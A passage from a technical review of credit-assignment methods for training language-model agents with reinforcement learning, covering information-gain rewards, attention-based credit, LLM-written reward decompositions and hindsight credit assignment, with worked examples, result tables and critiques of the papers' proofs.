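For search agents, the correct answer is often known during training. *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rewards each turn by how much it increases the probability that the agent's policy assigns to that answer. If a search raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6, it gets a reward of 0.5. The method, IGPO, rescales these gains and the final outcome separately within each group of runs before combining them. Unlike plain GRPO, it can still learn from a group in which every run fails, because some failed runs raise the answer's probability more than others.

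The probability of answering correctly now differs from the probability of eventually succeeding. Suppose a question asks for the birthplace of a film's director. The first search finds the director's name, and the second finds the birthplace. The first search may barely raise the probability of answering correctly, even though the second is impossible without it. IGPO would then give nearly all the credit to the second search.

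There is some evidence that the signal tracks useful searching. *CIGPO* (2026), which trains agents with a related measure, compares total information gain across 3,972 runs. The average was 4.06 for runs with a correct answer and 2.10 for runs with a wrong answer in a valid format, on a scale that differs from a plain difference of probabilities, which could not exceed 1. The wrong runs still received about half as much credit as the correct ones, which may be fair if the agent found good evidence and then misread it. The paper also warns that the gap may only reflect easier questions in the correct runs.

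Two other methods use the same signal differently. *TIPS* computes the probability with a separate teacher model and adds the changes in it as potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses information gain to decide which unfinished runs to continue, and its ablations favor this over using information gain only for credit assignment. That method also needs a reference answer, which rules out many open-ended tasks.

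### Distance from past successes

For ALFWorld tasks, which have no written answer whose probability an agent could track, *T2SPO* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many turns remain before success. The method labels each state in a past successful run with the number of turns left in that run. To score a new state, it turns the state's text into a list of numbers and passes it, with 256 labelled examples, to TabPFN, a pretrained network that predicts a value for a new table row from the existing rows without further training. If the estimate falls from six turns to four, the step in between earns +2. The method then compresses and rescales this number and adds a small multiple of the result to GRPO's advantage.

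Remaining distance measures how many more turns successful runs need on average, not the chance of success. Suppose that skipping the detour in the key-and-door task saves a turn. Successful runs need an average of 1.5 more turns after the pickup and one more after the detour. The detour therefore earns +0.5, although it doesn't causally bring success any closer. Going straight to the right door earns +1.5, so the method still favours the shorter route.

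TabPFN's estimates are less reliable when an agent leaves the key behind, because no successful run contains such a state. The estimate has to be based on similar states, and an agent walking towards the door without a key looks much like one about to succeed. Zhang, He and colleagues name such dead ends as a limitation. They also tested a version in which up to a quarter of the examples came from failed runs, labelled with the maximum number of turns. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate in ALFWorld from 83.6% to 89.3%, but lowered success in WebShop with both model sizes.

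The main results use successful examples only. The table also includes GiGPO, which compares different actions that runs took from the same state.

| Model size and task | GRPO | GiGPO | T2SPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, ALFWorld | 72.8% | 86.7% | 74.7% |
| 1.5 billion, WebShop | 56.8% | 65.0% | 73.7% |
| 7 billion, ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.8% | 83.6% |
| 7 billion, WebShop | 66.1% | 72.8% | 75.8% |

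The gain over GRPO in WebShop is large. In ALFWorld, the smaller model gained 1.9 points, but the standard deviation of its results across three training runs was 10 points. The comparison also favours T2SPO somewhat, because T2SPO starts with an archive of runs from an already trained agent, and the figures for the other methods come from an earlier paper. The paper acknowledges that T2SPO's rescaling and special rules for the end of a run break the guarantee of potential-based shaping.

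### Segments of reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, without any response from an environment along the way. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapts RUDDER to this case. It first splits the reasoning into segments at markers such as line breaks, then merges neighbouring segments in which the model had little uncertainty about what to write.

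The value of a half-finished chain of reasoning has two parts: the chance that the model answers now and is right, and the chance that it thinks further and is right later. For the first part, RREDCoT uses the probability of the reference answer y\*. For the second, it uses the probability of a written reference solution u\*. The credit of a segment, before normalization, is the change in both:

$$\sigma_t = \big[p_t(y^*) - p_{t-1}(y^*)\big] + \big[p_t(u^*) - p_{t-1}(u^*)\big]$$

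Here p_t is a probability given the reasoning up to segment t. The second bracket addresses the problem of the director's name by giving credit to a segment that makes the rest of the solution more likely, even if the model still can't reach the answer. However, it measures progress towards one particular solution. If the model is pursuing another valid proof, the estimates could be "nonsensical", according to the paper.

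RREDCoT is one of the few methods here whose credit has been compared with an independent estimate. Researchers stopped each chain of reasoning at up to 40 points, had the model finish it 20 times from each point, and counted the correct answers. RREDCoT's credit correlated fairly well with these estimates, especially late in the reasoning. The repeated sampling took about 80 GPU-hours, compared with about 0.3 for RREDCoT.

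A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 90.8% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition when trained with RREDCoT and 85.0% when trained with GRPO. GRPO was slightly ahead on the 2025 competition, 60.0% to 58.3%, and RREDCoT was ahead on the 2026 competition, 47.5% to 44.2%. Each competition has only 30 questions, and the RREDCoT runs used 1.5 to 2 times as much computing power.

### Do GRPO variants change the optimal policy?

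In the RREDCoT paper, Ielanskyi and colleagues also conclude that two variants of GRPO, BNPO and Dr. GRPO, violate return equivalence and change the optimal policy, because their token weights within a response don't sum to 1. Standard GRPO divides each token's credit by the length of the response, so its weights do sum to 1. BNPO instead divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, and Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed maximum length.

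The conclusion is wrong for a fixed divisor. The policy gradient multiplies every token by the full credit, without dividing. Dividing everything by the same constant makes the update smaller but doesn't change its direction, just as a lower learning rate would, so the optimal policy stays the same. BNPO's divisor is the same for every token in a batch but varies between batches, so it acts much like a learning rate that fluctuates a little.

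Dividing by each response's length changes the gradient's direction. Suppose two correct responses, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, each have an advantage of +0.6. Standard GRPO gives each token 0.006 in the short response and 0.0006 in the long one, while a fixed divisor of 1,000 gives every token in both 0.0006. Standard GRPO therefore reinforces short correct answers more strongly and penalizes long wrong answers less. The criticism that a method alters the objective thus applies more to standard GRPO than to Dr. GRPO.

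The mistake comes from treating credit weights as rewards. RUDDER's theorem is about rewards, and a reward moved to another step counts towards the return of every action up to that step. RREDCoT's weights only multiply the update for their own segment, so the theorem doesn't cover them either. In the main experiment, the weights also don't meet the paper's own condition. RREDCoT divides by the sum of absolute values, so the weights add up to less than 1 whenever some segments raise the probabilities and others lower them.

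### Knowledge from outside the runs

All of these methods derive the split from task data or a reference answer. A general-purpose language model can add prior knowledge, such as the fact that doors need keys. LaRe, by Qu and colleagues, uses GPT-4o for this once, before training. Given a description of the task, GPT-4o proposes several versions of a program that computes relevant factors from a state and action, then combines them into an improved one. LaRe runs the program on random examples and returns any errors to GPT-4o until the code works. A small network then learns to turn the factors into step rewards that add up to the score.

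Zhang's survey again describes a different method, in which a language model explains in words why each step of a run helped or harmed. LaRe's language model never reads a run. It writes a program that determines what information the reward network receives, which limits how the network can split the final score. If the program outputs whether the agent holds the key but not whether it took the detour, the network can't give the detour a reward of its own. More data can't make up for information the program omits. In some simulated tasks, agents trained with LaRe outperformed agents that received the true step rewards. Qu and colleagues take this as a sign that fitting the final score alone may not be enough for a good decomposition.

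*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to read finished runs. For each outcome, the model lists the earlier events that explain it and gives each event a weight between 0 and 1. This produces an explanation graph that links outcomes back to their causes. A simple program then drops the weak links, rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, and divides the reward among the causes in proportion to their weights. It can repeat this for the causes of those causes, up to a set depth. Each division passes on all the reward it receives, so the total doesn't change.

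In one of the paper's examples, a run of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, ends with a reward of 4 for collecting wood, making a wooden sword and collecting stone. The first round of links moves the 4 points to those three achievements. A second round moves reward further back, to events such as placing a table and making a pickaxe, which received none in the first round.

This second round can go wrong in the key-and-door task. Suppose Claude attributes success equally to the key and the right door, so each gets 0.5. If it then attributes opening the door to the key, the door's 0.5 moves to the key. The total is still 1, but the agent now receives all of it before choosing a door, so the reward no longer favours the right one.

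The Crafter experiments used only one round. With runs capped at 1,000 steps, the method's average return was about twice that of LaRe, while plain PPO stayed near the level of random play. In WordCraft, where the agent combines items to create new ones, all methods solved the easy version. On the harder one, the explanation method came close to a version that used the true recipes, while LaRe barely learned.

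A language model can largely guess the rules of these games from the names of things in them. Corcoll and colleagues tested this dependence on names in a simulated film recommender, where Claude divided each session's total reward among the films. An agent trained on Claude's division did better than one trained on an equal split. When the researchers hid the films' names from Claude, performance fell, even though the total reward was the same.

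## Credit read from attention weights

Corcoll and colleagues asked a language model to name the events that explain an outcome. A transformer trained to predict the outcome may already contain similar information, because it predicts well only if it uses the steps that decide the score. Attention-based methods read each step's credit from the transformer's attention weights.

In an attention layer, each position in a sequence takes a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions. The weights come from a softmax, a function that turns similarity scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

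$$z_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i$$

Here v_i is a list of numbers computed from position i, and α_{t,i} is the weight that position t puts on it. According to *Decision Transformer* (2021), which treats reinforcement learning as sequence prediction, these weights let a layer assign "credit" by linking states to returns. Suppose the final prediction in the key-and-door task puts a weight of 0.5 on the key, 0 on the detour and 0.5 on the door. If the score is 1, the key and the door each get 0.5 of the credit and the detour gets none.

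The Transformer agents that Ni and colleagues tested failed when they had to assign credit to actions 250 steps earlier, so having attention inside the agent is not enough. A credit assignment method also has to turn the attention weights into rewards.

### Early methods

Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, used an agent that stores a summary of every step and retrieves these memories by attention. At a locked door, the agent can predict its reward only if it knows whether it has the key, so it learns to retrieve the memory of the pickup. Their method, Temporal Value Transport (TVT), uses each strong retrieval to send reward back. If a retrieval at step t′ puts weight w_{t′}(t) on an earlier step t, that step receives an extra reward:

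$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \lambda\, w_{t'}(t)\, \hat V_{t'+1}$$

V̂ is the predicted value just after the retrieval, and λ is a discount. Steps shortly before the retrieval receive no extra credit because ordinary learning already assigns credit to them.

In Key-to-Door, where a long stretch of apple picking separates the key from the door, the agent learned to fetch the key only when it used TVT. According to the paper, TVT can also send value to irrelevant steps when a task has no long delays. On one such task, the agent did slightly worse with TVT than without it.

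Other researchers trained a separate network to assign the credit. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used a transformer to split the final score of simulated robot runs among their steps. *Self-Attentional Credit Assignment for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, Marinier and colleagues, 2020) introduced SECRET, which trains a one-layer transformer to predict whether each reward in a run is positive, negative or zero. A step's credit is the sum of all later rewards, each multiplied by the attention weight the network gave that step when predicting that reward. SECRET averages this credit over many runs and uses the result as a shaping potential. Credit from a network trained on small mazes also sped up learning in larger ones.

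Synthetic Returns keeps the direct link between a reward and a distant step but drops the softmax. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, fit the reward at each step as

$$r_t \approx g(s_t)\sum_{k<t} c(s_k) + b(s_t)$$

where c(s_k) is the contribution of an earlier state, b(s_t) is the part that the current state explains, and g(s_t) is a gate between 0 and 1. The agent then receives c(s) as an extra reward whenever it enters state s. On the Atari game Skiing, which reports missed gates only at the end, the best run reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps. The previous record holder, Agent57, needed 43.5 billion. Results varied considerably between training runs.

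The gate lets this model represent the key-and-door task exactly, even if the state at the door doesn't show the key, because the gate opens only at the right door and the key contributes 1. The model still fails when the key and door colours must match. The red key would have to contribute more than the blue one at the red door and less at the blue door, but a gate that is never negative can't reverse their order. Raposo and colleagues also acknowledge that when several states predict the same reward, nothing determines which of them gets the credit.

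### Attention in a reward model

RED, described above, spreads a reward model's score over a response by also scoring every unfinished version of it. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid those unreliable partial scores. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), takes the weights that the reward model used when it scored the full response. Token t receives

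$$r_t = \beta\,\alpha_t R + (1-\beta)\,R\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]$$

R is the score and T is the last token. α_t is the attention weight from the final position to token t in the reward model's last layer, averaged over the layer's heads and rescaled to sum to 1 over the response. β controls how much of the score moves away from the last token. Scoring already computes these weights, so the method needs almost no extra computation.

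Chan and colleagues argue that ABC is a form of potential-based shaping and so leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Their potential is the score multiplied by the attention accumulated so far:

$$\Phi(s_t) = R\sum_{i \le t}\alpha_i$$

This rises by α_t R at token t, as required. But a potential must depend only on the current state, and here both R and the weights depend on how the response ends. The same partial response has a different potential for each ending, so the proof doesn't hold as stated.

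The conclusion is still correct because the weights sum to 1, so the rewards for each response add up to R for any β. ABC is therefore strictly return-equivalent, and RUDDER's first theorem applies. This argument is simpler than the paper's and also covers β = 1, which the paper's argument excludes.

The experiments compared ABC with leaving the whole score at the end and with dividing it equally among the tokens. The table shows the average reward during training.

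| Task | Score at the end | Equal split | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Single-turn dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

The film-review results are the best evidence that the weights contain useful information, because an equal split lowered the reward and ABC raised it. ABC also matched ordinary training's best result in fewer than half as many training steps. For summaries, the differences are within the margin of error. In dialogue, the equal split achieved about six-sevenths of ABC's gain, so most of the benefit came from spreading the reward rather than from the attention weights. ABC's dialogue responses were rated better than those of ordinary training 69% of the time in GPT-based grading, but that comparison did not include the equal split.

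### Keeping one attention entry

ABC needs a reward model trained on human judgements. ARES (Attention-based REward Shaping), by Holmes and Chi (2025), in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards*, needs only a set of recorded runs with their final scores. It trains a small transformer to predict the score from the whole run. If f stands for everything the network does after the attention step, the prediction is

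$$\hat R = f\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i v_i\Big)$$

To find the reward for step t, ARES runs the network again with every attention weight in the last row set to zero except the one for that step:

$$\hat r_t = f(\alpha_t v_t)$$

The remaining weight keeps its original value, because setting it to 1 would discard what the network learned about how much the step matters. ARES stores the resulting rewards in a table, and a new agent receives the reward of the stored state and action closest to its own.

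These rewards don't have to add up to the score, because f is not linear and its outputs for separate steps need not sum to its output for all of them together. The network was also never trained on inputs with all but one step blanked out. ARES therefore lacks return equivalence and any guarantee about the optimal policy, and the paper describes the approach as "justified purely by the practical results".

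An agent can repeatedly collect a mistakenly positive reward by going in circles. Holmes and Chi made one of their test tasks harder in a way that exposes this problem, and they report that LSTM-based shaping methods had it.

The tests of ARES covered 13 combinations of task and learning algorithm, with the entire score delayed to the end. When the recorded runs came from an agent in training, which included some good runs, ARES performed strongly in ten and poorly in three. When the runs came from an agent acting at random, ARES beat learning from the delayed score in seven, roughly matched it in four and did worse in two. Even very poor runs can therefore provide usable rewards, and some of these random datasets contained only 1,000 or 2,000 steps.

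### Attention across long agent runs

*ATTNSR* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents, using the agent's own attention weights. PPO already passes each finished run through the policy network to compute action probabilities, and Attention Step Reward (AttnSR) records the weights during that pass.

AttnSR first adds up the token weights to measure how much attention the output at step j puts on an earlier step k, counting both the agent's output and the environment's response. It calls this G[j, k] and traces relevance back from the last step K, which has relevance 1:

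$$a_k = 0.85\sum_{j>k} a_j\, G[j,k]$$

A step can therefore earn credit indirectly. If the last step puts weight on step 5, and step 5 put weight on step 2, some relevance reaches step 2. AttnSR does this separately in six layers, reduces the shares of recent steps to offset attention's preference for them, and combines the layers into shares p_k that sum to 1. Each step before the last then receives

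$$s_k = 0.25\, C\,(R - \bar R)\, p_k$$

R̄ is a running average of past scores. C is a confidence factor between 0 and 1. It is high when the last step puts enough weight on the history, the shares are concentrated on a few steps, and the layers agree. The original score stays at the end.

The extra rewards change the total return, so the method does not guarantee the same optimal policy. But the change is at most 0.25 and has the same sign as R − R̄, so when runs either succeed or fail, every success still earns more than every failure.

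With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, AttnSR solved 97.1% of 274 ALFWorld tasks, compared with 91.2% for PPO. It solved 20 tasks that PPO failed and failed 4 that PPO solved, so the choice of test tasks is unlikely to explain the difference. But the comparison uses only one training run per method, and ALFWorld scores can vary widely between runs, as T2SPO's results show. A method that uses a language model as a judge solved only one task fewer than AttnSR.

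A control replaced the attention shares with shares that grew with the step number. It reached 92.3%, so spreading reward by position did not reproduce the gain. The control also dropped the confidence factor, so the attention shares may not explain the whole difference. Chan and colleagues had less success with attention weights from the model being trained. A version of ABC that used them did about as well as leaving the score at the end.

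Results on the other two benchmarks were weaker. In WebShop, success rose from 40.2% to 41.0% while the average score fell from 70.7% to 69.7%. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulator of scientific procedures, success rose from 28.6% to 30.9%, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The average ScienceWorld run became 30% shorter, partly because the agent gave up earlier on some tasks it failed.

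### Blame for a good step

Softmax weights are never negative, so a plain attention split gives every step of a run credit of the same sign. There is nothing to divide if failure scores 0, and every step with any weight gets negative credit if failure scores below 0. The table shows the failed run in which the agent picks up the key, takes the detour and opens the wrong door. The attention split divides GRPO's −0.4 among these steps using weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5.

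| Step | True advantage | GRPO | Attention split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the key | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Takes the detour | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Opens the wrong door | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Attention spares the detour but still blames the key. Better weights could reduce that blame to zero but could never turn it into credit.

ABC has this limitation, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it treats the good and bad parts of a response alike. *TAR²* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025) divides a team's score among agents as well as over time, and it also makes every share a positive fraction of the total. AttnSR can give negative rewards, but the rewards it gives within a run all have the same sign. In the failed run above, with an average score of 0.4 and full confidence, the key and the detour share a penalty of 0.1. The door gets none of it because it is the last step, although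 PPO's critic can still penalize that choice.

Synthetic Returns avoids the problem because its contributions can be any number. In a version of the game Catch that reports the total only at the end, its rewards rose when the agent caught a ball and dipped slightly when it missed. ARES can also give steps in the same run different signs, because it passes each weighted step through the rest of the network, whose output can be positive or negative. SECRET's individual shares have the sign of the reward they come from, but its shaping rewards are differences between averages over many runs, so a step in a failed run can still receive a positive shaping reward.

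An agent can still learn the right behaviour from credit that has the wrong sign in one run if it compares runs. Hung and colleagues tested TVT on a task where taking one key led to a final reward of −1, taking the other led to −10, and taking neither led to −20. TVT learned the task even though every outcome was negative.

However, attention weights can bias GRPO's credit, which is otherwise correct on average over many runs. Suppose a method multiplies each run's GRPO advantage by the weight on the step, and the detour has a weight of 0.2 in successful runs and 0.1 in failed ones. The detour's average credit is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.024, although it has no effect on the outcome. Unless skipping the detour has the same imbalance in its weights, training will favour taking it.

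### Does attention show what mattered?

An attention weight describes one part of a network's calculation. A large weight makes no difference to the prediction if later layers don't use the information it brings in. By the last layer of a deep network, each position also carries information from earlier positions, so weight on one word may draw on information from another. *ATTNSR* cites Jain and Wallace's "Attention is not Explanation" (2019) to warn that attention alone does not establish a causal contribution, and calls its own weights a heuristic signal of relevance.

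Even a perfect explanation of the network's prediction could assign credit wrongly, because a step can be evidence of success without causing it. Suppose the agent checks its pockets during the detour and sees the key. The network can then predict the score from the detour and the door, with no weight on the pickup. The detour gets the credit because it revealed that the agent had the key. ARES's masking doesn't solve this, because it changes only the predictor's input, not the run itself.

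Ferret and colleagues came closest to testing attention credit against known causes. In their Triggers environment, an agent moves around a grid containing switches and prizes. A prize is worth +1 if the agent has already activated every switch and −1 otherwise, so the rules determine what would happen if it missed one. When attention weights above 0.2 were counted as credit, their method, SECRET, credited 94% of the steps that activated a switch, and 96% of the steps it credited were switch activations.

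This result required limiting the network's view to the 3 × 3 squares around the agent. Activated switches disappear from the grid, so a view of the whole grid would have shown that none were left. The network could then have predicted the reward from the current view without attending to the earlier activations, a problem known as explaining away.

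## Credit as the change in an action's probability once the outcome is known

Attention weights show which steps a network used to predict an outcome. Hindsight credit assignment instead works from the outcome back to the action. If an action is more common among runs with a given outcome than among all runs, the method links the action to that outcome.

In *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019), Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues proposed measuring an action's credit by how much its probability changes once the outcome is known. They proposed this because standard methods use time as a rough guide to relevance, so the most recent actions get the most credit. Standard methods also learn only about the action the agent took.

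### The hindsight ratio

Let h(a | s, z) be the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that the run ended with return z. The hindsight ratio ρ divides this by the policy's probability, π(a | s). By Bayes' rule, it also measures how much the action changed the chance of that return:

$$\rho = \frac{h(a \mid s, z)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(z \mid s, a)}{P(z \mid s)}$$

If runs score only 0 or 1, the ratio for success, ρ, is Q(s, a) / V(s). The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is therefore V(s) × (ρ − 1).

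Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that the advantage can also be written as an average over runs in which the agent takes action a:

$$A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s, Z)}\right) Z\right]$$

Z is the return that follows. Multiplying each return by π/h cancels the effect of having chosen a, so the second part averages to V(s), leaving Q(s, a) − V(s). The bracket times Z is the action's credit from a single run.

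The table applies the formula to the successful run in the key-and-door task.

| Step | Probability under the policy | Probability given success | Hindsight ratio | Credit in this run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the key | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Takes the detour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Opens the right door | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.2 |

The credits add up to 0.7, although the run beat the expected score by only 0.6. Unlike RUDDER, the formula doesn't fix their total, but it is correct on average over runs. Picking up the key leads to success 80% of the time, so its average credit is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is its true advantage.

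The proof assumes that every possible return can still occur after action a. That assumption fails here, because the agent can't succeed without the key. Every run that leaves the key behind scores 0, so that choice gets zero credit, although its true advantage is −0.4. The wrong door also gets 0 instead of −0.8. Training still moves in the right direction, because the better options get positive credit, but the average update is half its proper size for the key and a fifth for the door. When only one of two options can lead to success, the update is multiplied by the probability of the other option. That probability falls as the agent improves, so learning slows.

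A second version of the method avoids this problem. It uses the later state in which the reward arrived and multiplies the reward by ρ for every available action, including those the agent didn't take. In a successful run, ρ is 2 for taking the key and 0 for leaving it. Since 40% of runs succeed, the averages are 0.8 and 0, which are the correct Q-values.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on small artificial tasks, averaging results over 100 training runs. In one task, each state offered a shortcut to the goal, and the state-based version estimated the shortcut's advantage well even when the policy rarely took it. In another, only the first action mattered and random rewards followed. The state-based version performed best despite this noise, but the return-based version did only about as well as an ordinary policy gradient, because it first had to learn how the noise affected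 the return. Two years later, *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still described the method as largely theoretical.

### Conditioning on the reward instead of the state

The state-based version depends on how much detail the state contains. Suppose the final state in the key-and-door task records whether the agent took the detour. In a run that took the detour, its hindsight probability given that state is 1 and its ratio is 2, the same as for the key. Each successful run therefore reinforces whichever choice the agent made about the detour. These errors cancel on average but add noise.

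*Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) proved that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the state-based method is no better than crediting each action with all the reward that follows it. The paper's method, COCOA (counterfactual contribution analysis), conditions on the reward instead of the state. Learning that the run scored 1 doesn't change the probability of the detour, so the detour's ratio returns to 1.

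The COCOA paper also proves, in a simplified setting, that the less an outcome reveals about earlier actions, the lower the noise, as long as the outcome still determines the reward. In a version of Key-to-Door, COCOA kept performing well as the distance between key and door grew, while the state-based method got worse. When different objects give the same reward, the reward value alone doesn't distinguish them, so COCOA needs a learned description of the object.

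COCOA applies the ratio only to later rewards and credits each action with its full immediate reward, which is a problem if that reward is random. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) showed this in a 50-step task where only the first action matters and nearly every step gives a random reward. Even with exact hindsight probabilities, COCOA learned much more slowly than the paper's corrected version, R-HCA, which also applies the ratio to immediate rewards. For agents scored only at the end, the correction affects only the last step.

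Ramesh and colleagues also explain that hindsight probabilities are hard to learn because they change whenever the policy does, so the network that estimates them can't rely on old runs. An ordinary critic remains the better choice when useful feedback comes soon after an action.

### HCAPO: asking the agent's own model

For a language-model agent, an action is a piece of text, and a separate network would have to assign probabilities to a vast number of possible texts. HCAPO (hindsight credit assignment policy optimization), the method of Tan and colleagues, uses the agent's own model instead. It adds the successful final state to the prompt for each step, then measures how probable the model finds the action that the agent took:

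$$\text{score}(a_t) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{5\,|a_t|}\sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j}, s_t, s_{\text{final}})\right)$$

Here y_j are the tokens of the action and |a_t| is the number of tokens, included so that long actions aren't penalized for their length. The 5 is a temperature. The model only scores existing text, and this scoring took about 8% of training time.

The denominator of the hindsight ratio should be the policy's probability of the action. HCAPO instead uses the average score of the run's steps, and clips the resulting ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. Tan and colleagues justify using this average with the law of total probability, which says that an action's policy probability is the average of its hindsight probabilities over all possible outcomes. But HCAPO averages over different actions under a single outcome, which gives a different quantity.

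The table shows the downside of this substitution for the successful run. It assumes the model's hindsight probabilities are exact and leaves out the temperature. The run's average is (1 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.83.

| Step | True ratio | HCAPO's ratio before clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up the key | 2 | 1.2 |
| Takes the detour | 1 | 0.6 |
| Opens the right door | 1.25 | 1.2 |

The detour should have a neutral value of 1, but its value is well below that. The key and the door get equal credit, although the key did more to raise the chance of success. An action that the policy almost always takes, whatever the outcome, would get as much credit as the key.

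The temperature shrinks both these errors and the useful differences. It takes the fifth root of each probability, which brings the ratios to about 1.05, 0.91 and 1.05. HCAPO multiplies these ratios by the run's discounted score, standardizes the results over the group of runs, and adds them to GRPO's advantage. Without the discount, the final credit in the example is about 2.5 each for the key and the door and 2.3 for the useless detour, so the added term mostly repeats GRPO's signal.

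A "do-no-harm" mask sets the second term to zero wherever it is negative in a successful run, so a mistaken hindsight score can't reduce a step's credit below its GRPO value. The mask doesn't protect failed runs. A failed run scores 0, and multiplying that by any ratio still gives 0, so every step receives the same extra penalty. The penalty for picking up the key roughly doubles.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, HCAPO nevertheless reached a success rate of 91.4% in ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO, and 73.8% in WebShop, compared with 66.1%. GiGPO, which doesn't use hindsight, came within one point of HCAPO on both, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. In an ablation with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ALFWorld success rose steadily from 72.8% to 87.0% as the second term's weight increased from 0 to 1. This doesn't isolate the effect of the hindsight ratio,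 because the second term also contains a discount of 5% per step that GRPO lacks. In a successful run of 20 steps, the discount alone makes the last step's score more than two and a half times the first step's, while the clipped ratio can vary only 1.5-fold. The paper doesn't include a test with every ratio fixed at 1, which would separate the two effects.

The discount may also help explain why HCAPO's WebShop runs shortened to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO. Tan and colleagues attribute the shorter runs to the hindsight score, which they use to identify redundant actions.

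The model readily identified a final action, such as cleaning an object, as useful, but sometimes scored the necessary steps before it, such as walking to the right place, too low. ALFWorld success with the larger model rose from 91.4% to 96.9% when each step's value was averaged with the next step's, but success with the smaller model barely changed.

### GraphHCA: computing the ratio from pooled runs

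Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid the prompt altogether. If an action always leads to the same next state s′, and the chance of success depends only on the current state, the hindsight ratio for success has a closed form:

$$\rho = \frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)}$$

Φ is the chance of success from a state under the current policy. In the successful run, Φ goes from 0.4 to 0.8, stays at 0.8 and then reaches 1, which gives the correct ratios of 2, 1 and 1.25.

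To estimate Φ, the method merges identical states from eight runs of the same task into a graph. Φ is 1 at success and 0 at failure. For any other state, it is 0.95 times the average value of the states that followed it, weighted by how often the runs moved to each one. The factor of 0.95 gives higher values to shorter routes to success and guarantees a unique solution even if the agent returned to earlier states.

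The raw credit of a step is the change in log Φ, where Φ has a floor of 0.01 because the logarithm of zero is undefined. If we ignore the discount, the three steps of the successful run get 0.69, 0 and 0.22. In the failed run, the key still gets 0.69 and the wrong door gets −4.38. Unlike HCAPO, GraphHCA can therefore find a good step in a failed run, provided that other runs succeeded from the same state.

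The method then standardizes these credits among all steps that leave the same state. The value of the starting state cancels, so the ranking of actions depends only on where each one led. Zhu and colleagues derive their credit from hindsight, but in practice they compare estimated values of states, as a critic does. They get these values from a table of visited states instead of a second network. This takes about 0.14 seconds per training iteration.

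Their best evidence comes from changing how the graph combines values. When a state took the value of its best observed continuation instead of the average, success in ALFWorld with the smaller model fell from 95.7% to 90.1%. That was close to the 91.0% of GraphGPO, an earlier method that rewards progress along the shortest path through the same kind of graph. How often a state leads to success therefore seems to provide useful information beyond distance.

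### RELACE: scoring the action with and without the outcome

*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) restores the denominator that HCAPO dropped. It scores each action twice with the same model, once in its original context and once with the run's final observation added, and divides the second score by the first. It then divides this ratio by its average over the run and clips the result to between 0.8 and 1.2. With exact probabilities, the actions in the successful run get 1.2, 0.8 and 0.88. The key now ranks above the door, but the detour still falls below 1.

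RELACE multiplies these weights by the discounted score and, like GiGPO, compares the results among runs that passed through a similar state. This removes the unfair penalty in the example, because taking and skipping the detour receive the same weight. RELACE also uses HCAPO's smoothing and mask.

On WebShop with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO succeeded in 73.8% of tasks. Weighting by the hindsight score alone raised this to 75.8%, and full RELACE reached 79.4%. The 3.6-point gain of full RELACE over the hindsight score alone supports keeping the denominator, though RELACE's results had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across training runs.

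The comparison with GiGPO is less clear because GiGPO used a discount of 0.95 per step and RELACE used 0.6. One step of delay therefore cuts a RELACE value by 40%, while moving from the highest to the lowest permitted hindsight weight cuts it by only a third. So, apart from smoothing, if two runs from the same state both succeed, the one that finishes a step sooner gets the higher value whatever the hindsight scores are.

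The table shows the success rates that each paper reports for the 7-billion-parameter model, along with its figure for GRPO.

| Method | ALFWorld | GRPO in the same paper | WebShop | GRPO in the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 77.6% | 73.8% | 66.1% |
| HCAPO with smoothing | 96.9% | 77.6% | not reported | |
| GraphHCA | 96.9% | 73.4% | 82.4% | 75.4% |
| RELACE | 97.7% | 83.3% | 82.3% | 75.0% |

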